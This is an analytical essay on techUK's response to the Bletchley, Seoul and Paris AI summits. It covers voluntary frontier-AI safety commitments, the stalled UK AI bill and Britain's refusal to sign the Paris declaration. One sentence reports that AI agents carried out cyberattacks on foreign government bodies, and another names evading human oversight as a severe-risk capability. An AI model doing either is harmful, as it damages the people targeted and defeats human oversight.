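# techUK's response to the 2024 Seoul and 2025 Paris AI summits

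## techUK and the first AI summit at Bletchley Park

techUK is the trade association that represents technology companies in the United Kingdom. Since November 2023 it has attended and commented on a series of international summits at which governments and AI companies discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government opened the series at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire, with a meeting about safety. Later hosts gave more room to investment and to the spread of AI through the economy. techUK wrote about the summits throughout that change, so its articles make it possible to ask how far the association changed too: from a safety framing, which presents AI policy mainly as the work of understanding and limiting risks from advanced models, to an opportunity framing, which presents it mainly as the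 work of gaining growth, investment and wider use.

There have been four AI summits. techUK's *AI Safety and Security* (2024), a web page that the association kept updating into 2025, lists the first three: Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, Seoul and online on 21 and 22 May 2024, and Paris from 6 to 11 February 2025. The fourth took place in New Delhi in February 2026. In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises on managing severe risks. The UK and the United States did not sign the final declaration in Paris.

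The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran British policy on the summits and was techUK's main government contact on them. In 2021, techUK started Tech7, a group of technology trade associations from the G7 countries and the EU. The AI Fringe, a programme of public events in London, runs alongside the official summits.

### Members, money and interests

techUK took its present form in 2013. Its stated purpose, in *About us*, begins "To champion our members and their technologies". techUK's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives the last full count of 1,142 member organisations, 63% of them small and medium-sized enterprises. In December 2026, techUK's *Become a Member* advertised a community of "over 1,100", with smaller firms making up over 65%. Any company that provides a digital technology, product, service or application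 can become a full member. Law firms, consultancies and accountancy practices with an interest in the sector can join as affiliates, according to techUK's membership brochure (2026).

Some of the companies that develop frontier AI are members of techUK. When it joined a government training scheme in January 2026, techUK (2026) named Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the members that had helped to found the scheme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not on that list, but they may still be members, because it covers only the scheme's founding partners.

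techUK's *Our board* listed no directors from the large AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon in December 2026. The directors came from companies such as Accenture, BT, Salesforce, Samsung, Intel and BAE Systems, and from many small firms. One of them, Jacqueline de Rojas, also chairs the Bletchley Park Trust. The large developers have had a more direct route into AI policy through a members' committee, the AI and Data Analytics Leadership Committee. Under techUK's terms of reference, the committee sets the strategic direction of the association's AI work and makes sure that this work reflects members' priorities. The committee that techUK (2024) announced for 2024 to 2026 included government affairs staff from Microsoft and IBM and a business development director from Huawei, alongside people from much smaller software firms, a law firm and the standards body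 BSI.

Members also pay for most of what techUK does. Subscriptions made up £9.03 million, about 80%, of its £11.25 million turnover in 2025. Training, conferences and events brought in £1.53 million, and project work £0.69 million. Government bodies paid £72,166 of the project income, less than 1% of turnover. The accounts do not break down subscriptions by member size, so it is unclear how much of the budget comes from the largest companies. The directors tie techUK's financial performance to its ability to show members "ongoing value".

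Part of that value is access to government. By its own count, techUK had 47 engagements with ministers and 283 meetings with civil servants in 2025, and answered more than 100 government consultations. It tells prospective members that it works with them to define policy positions "that will benefit the industry", and its international programme extends this work to the G7, the OECD and the World Trade Organization. An association that sells access has a reason to stay on good terms with ministers whatever they emphasise, and its comments on a summit they hosted should be read with that in mind.

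A summit's framing matters to techUK because it affects what governments do afterwards. A government that sees frontier AI mainly as a source of severe risk will tend to follow up with testing, reporting and perhaps binding duties, which fall first on the few companies that train the largest models. One that sees it mainly as a source of growth will tend to spend on computing power and skills and buy more AI for public services. Most of techUK's members sell or use AI but don't build frontier models, so far more of them stand to gain from the growth approach.

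Some of their interests favour safety, however. Customers who distrust AI will not buy it, and techUK's president, Sheila Flavell, wrote in the foreword to the 2025 accounts that public confidence in digital systems is essential to long-term growth. Some members also check AI systems for a living, and more testing means more work for them. techUK's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the association's AI work as involving AI safety organisations and leading firms in AI assurance, the market for testing and certifying such systems. techUK's AI and data programme aims to maximise the value and adoption of the technology while mitigating "the risks and barriers", a phrase that covers both the dangers of AI and the obstacles to selling it.

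### The summit

Rishi Sunak's government brought together an unusually wide group at Bletchley Park. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) listed the attendees as including Ursula von der Leyen for the EU, the UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the US Vice President Kamala Harris, officials from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. It also noted that the French president and the German chancellor had stayed away, and that some people had complained that few places had gone to civil society and campaign groups.

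On the first day, participants agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government (2023) said 28 countries and the EU had agreed on a shared understanding of "the opportunities and risks posed by frontier AI", and on the need for governments to work together on the most serious challenges.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss model testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists the participants as the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not list China.

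The British government also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body for evaluating frontier models. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had created in June 2023. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on to lead the institute. The IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* lists the Alan Turing Institute, Google DeepMind and the governments of Singapore and the United States among its planned partners. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as part of a plan described in ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*.

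techUK was more than a spectator. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary* it appears with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute as a host of discussions held before the summit, and its chief executive, Julian David, attended the summit itself.

### What techUK wrote on 6 November 2023

Four days after the summit closed, the association published techUK's *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), a three-minute read for members. Most of it is a list of six outcomes:

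- **The Bletchley Declaration.** techUK gave the number of signatories as 28 countries and counted the EU as one of them, where the government had counted it separately.
- **More summits.** South Korea would host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France the next full meeting in person after a year. (The Paris summit in fact came 15 months after Bletchley.)
- **The AI Safety Institute.** It would evaluate frontier systems, advance research on AI safety and share information among governments, companies and civil society. techUK added that the US, Singaporean, German, Canadian and Japanese governments had endorsed it, as had major frontier AI laboratories.
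- **A plan for safety testing.** Governments and AI companies agreed that models should undergo tests both before and after release, with a role for governments where national security, safety or harm to society was at stake.
- **AI for development.** The UK and its partners would put £80 million into AI projects in the world's poorest countries, beginning in Africa.
- **Computing power.** The government tripled its investment in the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded computing facility, from £100 million to £300 million. The money would connect the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol to a new one in Cambridge called Dawn, and give researchers more than 30 times the capacity of the largest public AI computing tools then in the country.

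Four of the six concern governing risk, while the £80 million is about spreading the benefits of AI. The supercomputers served both purposes. techUK described the investment as being for the AI Safety Institute and also as a bid to "further boost UK AI capabilities".

The opening of the article also combines opportunity with risk. techUK described the theme of the summit as "a responsible approach to seizing the opportunities of AI", and said world leaders wanted to enable humanity to seize those opportunities by "first seeking to understand and mitigate the potential risks" of frontier models. It likewise read the Declaration as recognising that seizing the opportunities required an international effort on risk.

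The government made the same argument in a ministerial statement of 9 November 2023: "if we are to seize the benefits of AI, we must tackle the risks" (UK Parliament, 2023). techUK was therefore largely repeating the host's argument, which already covered both opportunity and risk. With the article as a baseline, talk of opportunity in techUK's later writing is not evidence of a shift. Better evidence would be that techUK dropped the word "first", so that growth no longer depended on prior work on risk, or that it gave safety measures a clearly smaller share of its attention.

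The article's tone is approving. techUK wrote that Sunak "will be pleased" with the breadth of the agreement, and that both he and Michelle Donelan, the Science and Technology Secretary, would be happy with what the UK had achieved. The only caution comes near the end, where techUK wrote that "the proof will be in how these initial agreements and forums develop", and in whether they could lead to tangible progress between countries that often disagree. This is a reasonable test for governments, but techUK set no comparable test for the companies that had agreed to the testing plan, some of which are techUK members.

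The article praises the US, China and the EU for sharing a stage but does not mention that China was absent from the session on testing. It also does not mention the missing French and German leaders, the complaints from civil society, or techUK's hosting of one of the preparatory discussions. It names no specific danger from frontier models beyond the broad categories in the testing plan, and it does not discuss what testing might cost developers or whether it should be compulsory. Some of these omissions are natural in a short round-up for members, but they make the article better evidence of how techUK chose to describe the summit than of what techUK wanted from it.

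### The AI safety programme

techUK went on to build a standing programme around the subject. It began as a web page, techUK's *AI Safety Summit*, which reprinted most of the November article and added a conversation about the event between Julian David and Katherine Holden, then head of the association's work on data analytics, AI and digital identity. The later page, *AI Safety and Security*, carries the date 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the Seoul summit. Its opening paragraph presents the safety and security of AI as a shared priority of the state, business and civil society.

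The programme's stated purpose is to help members navigate AI safety policy as governments implement international agreements. This involves following AISI's aims and progress and the wider debate, particularly on the role of technical standards, arranging contact between companies and British bodies, including AISI, and making sure that "the voice of UK industry on AI safety" reaches the G7 and future summits.

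All of these are services to members. The description does not commit techUK to assessing models or checking whether members keep their safety promises. The programme gave companies early knowledge of possible requests from AISI and the summits, and a way to respond. It could also help safety policy, since a new institute needed companies' cooperation to test their commercial models.

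## The Seoul summit and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

techUK told its members about the Seoul summit in April 2024 with a short notice, techUK's *UK Government to partner on AI Safety with The Republic of Korea*, which mostly relayed the government's announcement. The summit would "advance the global AI safety agenda" just as developers were preparing to release more capable models, and Sunak and Donelan would co-chair sessions with their Korean counterparts. techUK also pointed members to the first International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with an advisory panel from 30 countries. The notice ended with the Manchester Prize, a government award of £1 million a year for ten years for AI that helps with problems such as climate change. techUK made no requests of its own.

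### The meeting of 14 May 2024

A week before the summit, techUK brought Donelan together with more than 50 senior representatives of member businesses. Donelan wanted the conversation to shape the government's approach to Seoul. She also told the meeting that the summit would widen its focus from "primarily safety" to safety, innovation and inclusion, so the government had already chosen a broader agenda before techUK's members spoke.

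Four people joined Donelan on stage: Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy; Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society; Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford; and Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive. No AI developer was on the panel. The speakers called for countries to work together on safety and discussed where AI safety overlaps with cybersecurity. They also talked briefly about AISI as a possible model for other countries, with each national institute specialising in its own area.

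Members then asked questions and made comments for DSIT to consider before the summit. They asked about showcasing good practice, building consumer trust, giving businesses confidence in the AI they deploy, and using regulation to guide innovation. They pressed hardest for talks that covered cross-border issues, such as "mutual recognition of standards and regulatory regimes", as well as the safety of advanced models.

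Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's tests or certificates, so a company does not have to repeat them. That would help any member that sells AI abroad, whether or not it builds frontier models. Mutual recognition does not have to weaken safety rules, but it can if countries accept each other's laxest tests. techUK did not say which companies made the request, so it is unclear whether frontier developers wanted it as much as the smaller firms did.

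techUK also gathered examples of AI in use and sorted them by the summit's three themes.

### What the companies promised

On the first day of the summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the official text, lists them. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. At least four of the signatories (Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft) are also techUK members. Zhipu.ai signed although China had been missing from the Bletchley session on testing six months earlier.

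The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that the government added more companies to the commitments on 7 February 2025, during the week of the Paris summit.

The text has three parts, which it calls outcomes. The first and longest deals with managing risk, and it works in steps:

1. A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It should take account of how people will use the model, how well its safeguards work, and the results of any outside evaluations.
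2. It sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
3. It explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. It sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below that level.

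Suppose a company considered it intolerable for a model to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It would have to test whether the model could do so, add safeguards if it could, and abandon the model if the safeguards did not work. Companies can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed them.

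Under the second outcome, companies assign named roles and enough resources to the work. Under the third, they publicly report how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They share the more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. They also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks.

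Each company had to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, explaining how it was doing all this and focusing on severe risks. The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (attempts to provoke unwanted behaviour from a model), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound.

Bengio was pleased that leading companies had signed and singled out their commitment to halt their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. That commitment is weaker than it looks, because each company decides where its thresholds lie, whether a model has crossed them, and whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". There is no inspector and no penalty, and a company can change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons.

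The commitments also gave the British government less than its role as co-host might suggest. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, and none of the 16 companies is headquartered in the UK. A company could therefore share its confidential safety information with the US or South Korean government, but not the British one, and still meet the commitments.

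### techUK's account of the summit

On 22 May, the summit's last day, techUK published *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*, which lists five outcomes. The first is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ten countries also agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, and the British government named ten finalists for the Manchester Prize, each of which would receive £100,000. On the second day, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, and AISI and its partners announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, which addresses the risks that arise when AI becomes part of larger systems and infrastructure.

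All of these except the prize concern risk. techUK was more specific about danger than it had been after Bletchley. It explained that the 27 nations would try to agree on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, such as helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight. This article contains no evidence that techUK was already moving away from safety in May 2024.

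The members' main request at the 14 May meeting had little visible effect on the summit. None of the five outcomes provides for mutual recognition of regulatory regimes. The nearest is the network of institutes, which aimed at "shared standards and testing methodologies". A company might one day benefit if several countries accepted the same safety test, but the network's purpose was to advance the science of AI safety, not to promote trade.

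techUK called the 16 companies' promises "a significant step towards establishing global norms and standards". There is a fair case for this. The signatories included firms from the US, China and the United Arab Emirates, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, and no treaty or national law then bound all of them to common rules on severe risks. A public promise also gives outsiders something to hold a company to.

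Still, techUK gave members little information with which to judge that verdict. It described the commitments as voluntary and as "a set of principles and practices", but did not name the signatories or mention the safety frameworks, the Paris deadline or the promise not to deploy a dangerous model. It also did not discuss enforcement or what would happen if a company broke its commitments. Of the omitted facts, the deadline was perhaps the most useful to the article's business readers, since it would have let members check the promises for themselves nine months later.

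Others wanted the promises to be binding. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), whose interim director had sat on techUK's panel in May, called in July for a bill on powerful models "as soon as is practicable". Its new director, Gaia Marcus, argued that these systems were already entering public services and the economy, bringing people risks as well as benefits. On this view, the main weakness of a voluntary approach was the lack of enforcement, because a company is most tempted to drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

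### The commitments since Seoul

Later evidence gives the critics some support. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted 12 companies that had published frameworks since the summit, although 16 had promised them in Seoul alone. The 12 scored between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

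Low scores against such a demanding standard do not prove that companies broke the commitments, which are much less detailed. However, companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when the commitment to stop should take effect.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what competitors did. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited this decision against it. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue, so the change is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the promise to stop. However, signatories may revise their approach if they explain themselves publicly, so a signatory can weaken its central promise and still argue that it is following the agreed procedure.

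By late 2026, a committee of MPs had reached a similar view of voluntary arrangements in general. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. Nor does it guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from their own. The committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. Four of them concern matters that the Seoul commitments leave largely to the companies:

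| Matter | Under the Seoul commitments | Gap the committee found in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | No definition of acceptable harms and thresholds |
| Access for government | Companies share sensitive details with trusted actors, as appropriate | No statutory powers for access to models |
| Outside checks | Companies consider outside evaluations, as appropriate | No independent verification of safety claims |
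| Stopping a model | The company promises to stop | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

### The plan for a British law

Before it came to power, Labour had promised to close part of this gap. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would bring in a statutory code. UKTN's *King’s Speech* explains that the code would have required AI developers to share safety test data with the government and AISI, which was then voluntary. Harbottle & Lewis' *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill* quotes Kyle as saying at London Tech Week in June, a few weeks after Seoul, that the aim was to "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code". Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* notes.

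The plan was narrow and would not have affected most of techUK's members. It would have turned something like the developers' existing promises into legal duties. A company that meant to keep its promises had less reason to fear this than an entirely new set of rules, but it would have lost the freedom to revise those promises and risked legal penalties.

Labour won the election in July 2024. In the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, it said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", but it did not announce a bill.

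techUK published its response as techUK's *The first King's Speech of the new Government sets economic growth*. It called the missing AI bill "one notable absence", said it had expected a narrow one on frontier models, and predicted more consultation. It did not say whether it was pleased or disappointed.

Tech Monitor reported that industry bodies including techUK had cautiously welcomed the government's proposals, but Julian David's full statement did not extend that welcome to the AI plan. David said that the measures on data reform, cybersecurity law, planning, investment, skills and devolution "all hold promise". He mentioned AI only in the next paragraph, which begins with "However". He asked there for "close collaboration with industry" as the government drafted new laws on AI and employment rights, and for "the right balance between new laws and promoting the economic growth" that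 the Prime Minister needed.

In the statement, David assumed that some law on frontier AI was coming and asked for a say in its contents, without supporting or opposing binding rules. This is a common position for a trade association that does not want to fall out with a new government. It also avoided a possible dispute among techUK's members, since a narrow law would burden a few of them and might reassure the customers of the rest.

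Three weeks later, techUK responded to a DSIT consultation on a proposed code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, and its response gives a little more evidence of what members thought about new AI rules. Some members agreed with the government's approach, but techUK (2024) told the department that most of those who contributed saw no need for a new national code. If members were reluctant to accept a code of practice on security, they seem unlikely to have wanted a statutory one for frontier models, but the frontier developers may not have been among those who replied.

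The bill did not arrive, and nearly two years later the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no dedicated AI bill either, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Pressure for one grew that autumn under a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, after reports that AI agents from American laboratories had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies abroad. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law. Even if Narayan were right, his argument covers only models trained in Britain, and the Seoul signatories mostly train theirs elsewhere.

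On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Critics thought it went much further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argued that ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and sanction those that refused. If an energy company used a model, for example, the model's developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier. On that reading, a cybersecurity law might give Britain some of the powers Kyle had promised, without the debate that a separate AI bill would bring.

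Burnham conceded on 30 November that the cybersecurity bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. But Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had set no timetable for an AI bill. The government hoped instead to win agreement among the G20 countries by November 2027 on human oversight, incident reporting and independent evaluation, among other things.

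A week later, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, more bluntly rejected calls for a new AI law. In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, he warned that Britain could lose access to powerful models from abroad if it legislated to slow development, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026). Some evidence supports this concern. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU, where a comprehensive AI law applies. The difference between the UK and the EU is modest, though, and Reynolds was arguing against a law that would slow AI down, whereas Kyle had originally proposed making companies share their safety data.

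## The Paris summit and the unsigned declaration

On 13 January 2025, four weeks before leaders met in Paris, the UK Government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a plan to build AI infrastructure and spread the use of AI. In a foreword to the government's response, the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". The plan came from Matt Clifford, who also became Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities. The government broadly accepted its 50 recommendations.

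Public computing capacity would grow twentyfold by 2030. AI Growth Zones would bring AI development to areas in need of regeneration, a National Data Library would open up public datasets, and a "sovereign AI" unit would help British AI companies with computing power, data and recruitment. Regulators would have to report each year on AI innovation. Clifford also wanted a central body with statutory powers and a higher tolerance for risk, which could step in if existing regulators did too little to help. The government agreed in principle but did not commit to creating the body.

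techUK's response, *The UK's AI moment*, "strongly welcomes" the plan, including the measures on regulators, and says that many of the recommendations reflect priorities techUK had long championed. Its only complaints were that the government had promised too little or too vaguely. There was no commitment to an exascale computer (a machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second), no plan for semiconductor supply, and not enough detail on visas or funding. Julian David wanted more detail within six months on how ministers would carry out the plan.

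techUK's response to the growth plan briefly mentions AI assurance and future regulation, but does not mention AISI or the severe risks of frontier models. This is weak evidence that techUK had lost interest in safety, because a response to a growth plan will naturally focus on growth. The response is better evidence of how much techUK felt it had won. A week later, *A note from techUK CEO, Julian David* told members that the association had called for an updated AI strategy in March 2024 and that the new government had taken the idea forward. When the government reported on the plan's first year in January 2026, techUK welcomed the report and, in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), asked for faster results.

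### The preview of 30 January

techUK previewed the Paris summit for its members in *What do we expect from the France AI Action Summit* (2025). It described how the summits had progressed from Bletchley's focus on governance and safety, through Seoul's three themes, to five working groups in France: international governance, the future of work, security and safety, AI in the general interest, and innovation and culture. techUK said this reflected how the global dialogue had "matured beyond initial safety concerns to broader topics and participation".

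The agenda had widened, but "matured" also suggests that the focus on safety belonged to an early stage of the talks and that moving past it was progress. However, France had chosen the agenda, and techUK was explaining it to members, partly in France's own terms. The preview also gives the security and safety group as much space as each of the other four. According to techUK, that group would build on Bletchley and Seoul by developing common safety standards and open technical tools, and would address cybersecurity and the manipulation of information.

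techUK called the moment "pivotal" because the summit followed the British plan and an American announcement of $500 billion in private investment in AI infrastructure. Both of those are about building AI.

### techUK's week in Paris and London

Staff from the association were in Paris from 6 to 11 February. They published five short daily reports, starting with techUK's *AI Action Summit* (2025). (The reports for the second and fifth days are headed "AI Safety Summit", although France had dropped "Safety" from the name.) Each of the five covers events on growth and events on safety or governance:

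| Date | Growth, investment and adoption | Safety, ethics and governance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | "AI for Growth" at the British Embassy | First day of a conference on safe and ethical AI |
| 7 February | A French industry event on the promise of AI | Second day of the conference; a Tech7 meeting; a new OECD reporting framework |
| 9 February | Matt Clifford on AI as an engine of growth; a $20 billion investment in French infrastructure | Demonstrations of tests for bias and other flaws; Yoshua Bengio on evidence in policymaking |
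| 10 February | The summit's opening, with a panel on AI in science | A session on AI literacy and transparency |
| 11 February | Panels on AI adoption and public services in London | A panel on trustworthy AI in Paris; a report on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products |

techUK supported the embassy event, whose full title was "AI for Growth: Fostering UK-France Collaboration". Feryal Clark, the AI minister, spoke there alongside the British ambassador, the chair of the government's Industrial Strategy Advisory Council and the head of public affairs at Mistral AI. Participants discussed how banks, professional firms, life sciences companies and telecoms operators could use AI, and what computing power and skills they would need.

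The conference on safe and ethical AI was the first held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new charity. About 700 people from 65 countries attended in person, and the speakers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. techUK praised the conference for bringing together groups that usually worked on AI risk separately. In its report on the second day, techUK passed on practical proposals from participants, such as registering models and preventing accidents. It also repeated a comparison by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who likened AI to an aeroplane that carries all of humanity and must never crash. techUK said the metaphor showed why responsible development was critical.

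Clark gave the keynote speech at the Tech7 meeting that day, and David took part in a panel. He spoke about the Hiroshima process, the G7's work on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which had moved to the OECD. The OECD had just launched a framework for companies to report how they were applying the code, and techUK called this a key outcome of the day.

On 9 February, techUK staff attended an event run by Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems for their effects on society. They then heard Clifford and Bengio speak at a programme hosted by the Tony Blair Institute. According to techUK, two of its members, the AI company Faculty and the chipmaker AMD, argued there that AI strategy could no longer be separated from economic, energy and industrial strategy.

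David addressed a US Chamber of Commerce dinner on 10 February. techUK described his remarks as optimistic. He praised Britain's "balanced approach between safety principles and innovation" and stressed the importance of international dialogue on safety and of spreading the benefits of AI. techUK published only a summary of the speech, and the summary does not mention the declaration that Britain declined to sign the next day.

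On the last day, David joined a panel on national AI plans, and techUK's head of international policy, Sabina Ciofu, spoke on trustworthy AI at an AI Fringe event in Paris. In London, Sue Daley, techUK's director of technology and innovation, chaired two AI Fringe panels at the British Library. One, "The Industrialisation of AI", was about supporting adoption across the economy. The other was about using AI in public services, and the importance of trust and good data in doing so. Kanishka Narayan, then a backbench MP and later AI minister, was a panellist.

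techUK did not ignore safety that week. Its staff went to safety events on several days and reported them warmly. But there was a difference in the part it played. The events that techUK hosted or supported under its own name were mostly about growth and adoption, while at the main safety conference it was one participant among hundreds. That fits the interests of most of its members.

### What the declaration contains

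The summit ended on 11 February with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), known as the Paris declaration. It covers civil uses of AI only and creates no legal duties. The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
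- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- using AI in ways that improve work and bring sustainable growth;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

They also announced a platform for public interest AI, with nine countries as founding members, which would support shared data, models and training. The International Energy Agency would help track AI's energy use, and a network of observatories would study its effects on jobs.

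The declaration has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons, loss of human control or the thresholds for severe risk that 27 nations had agreed at Seoul to develop.

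Several people who worked on AI safety thought this was far too little. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Russell, whose aeroplane metaphor techUK had passed on to members a few days earlier, said the only plan for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless" (Carroll, 2025, *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*).

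### Who signed

Press counts of the signatory countries range from 58 to 61, mainly because some reporters counted organisations as countries. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 names: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) gave the same breakdown on the day. The 60 countries reported in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* probably include the two unions.

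The French presidency's press office circulated a longer list on 11 February, with 73 numbered entries. It names 57 countries, with Estonia listed twice and Cambodia missing, and 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. French officials had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, so Cambodia may have signed late. Computer Weekly's figure of 61 countries matches neither list. The best count is 58, including China, India, Japan and all 27 EU members.

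The declaration is easy to confuse with the later *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which came out of a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Paris Call is about frontier models and cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten AI companies signed it, along with France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Britain and the United States signed neither text.

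### Why Britain and the United States refused

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because it felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street added that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

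Taken at face value, this means the declaration was too weak on security, which is close to what Marcus and Russell thought. The text gives this reading some support, since it contains nothing specific about national security. Three days later the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, which also fits a greater emphasis on security. The declaration's limit to civil uses is a poorer explanation, because a footnote describes it as the approach of previous summits, including Britain's own.

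Ministers never explained which words they had objected to. Clark told UKTN that British negotiators had sought changes until "the eleventh hour" (*We'll follow that quickly*, 2025). In a written answer to Parliament on 7 March, she said they had worked for a text that balanced opportunity with security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated the original reasons in a letter to a fellow peer in July. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with".

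The obvious alternative explanation is that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether the government objected to anything in particular or was trying to please President Trump and American investors. Downing Street denied that the decision was about the US, and a spokesperson for Starmer was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Without the draft amendments, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. The government did join the summit's coalition on sustainable AI and back a separate statement on cybersecurity, so it did not reject the whole French agenda.

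The US did not immediately explain its decision, so its reasons have to be inferred mostly from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Vance argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that countries should beware of partnerships with authoritarian regimes. LBC also mentioned reports that American officials disliked the declaration's wording, which reportedly included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI".

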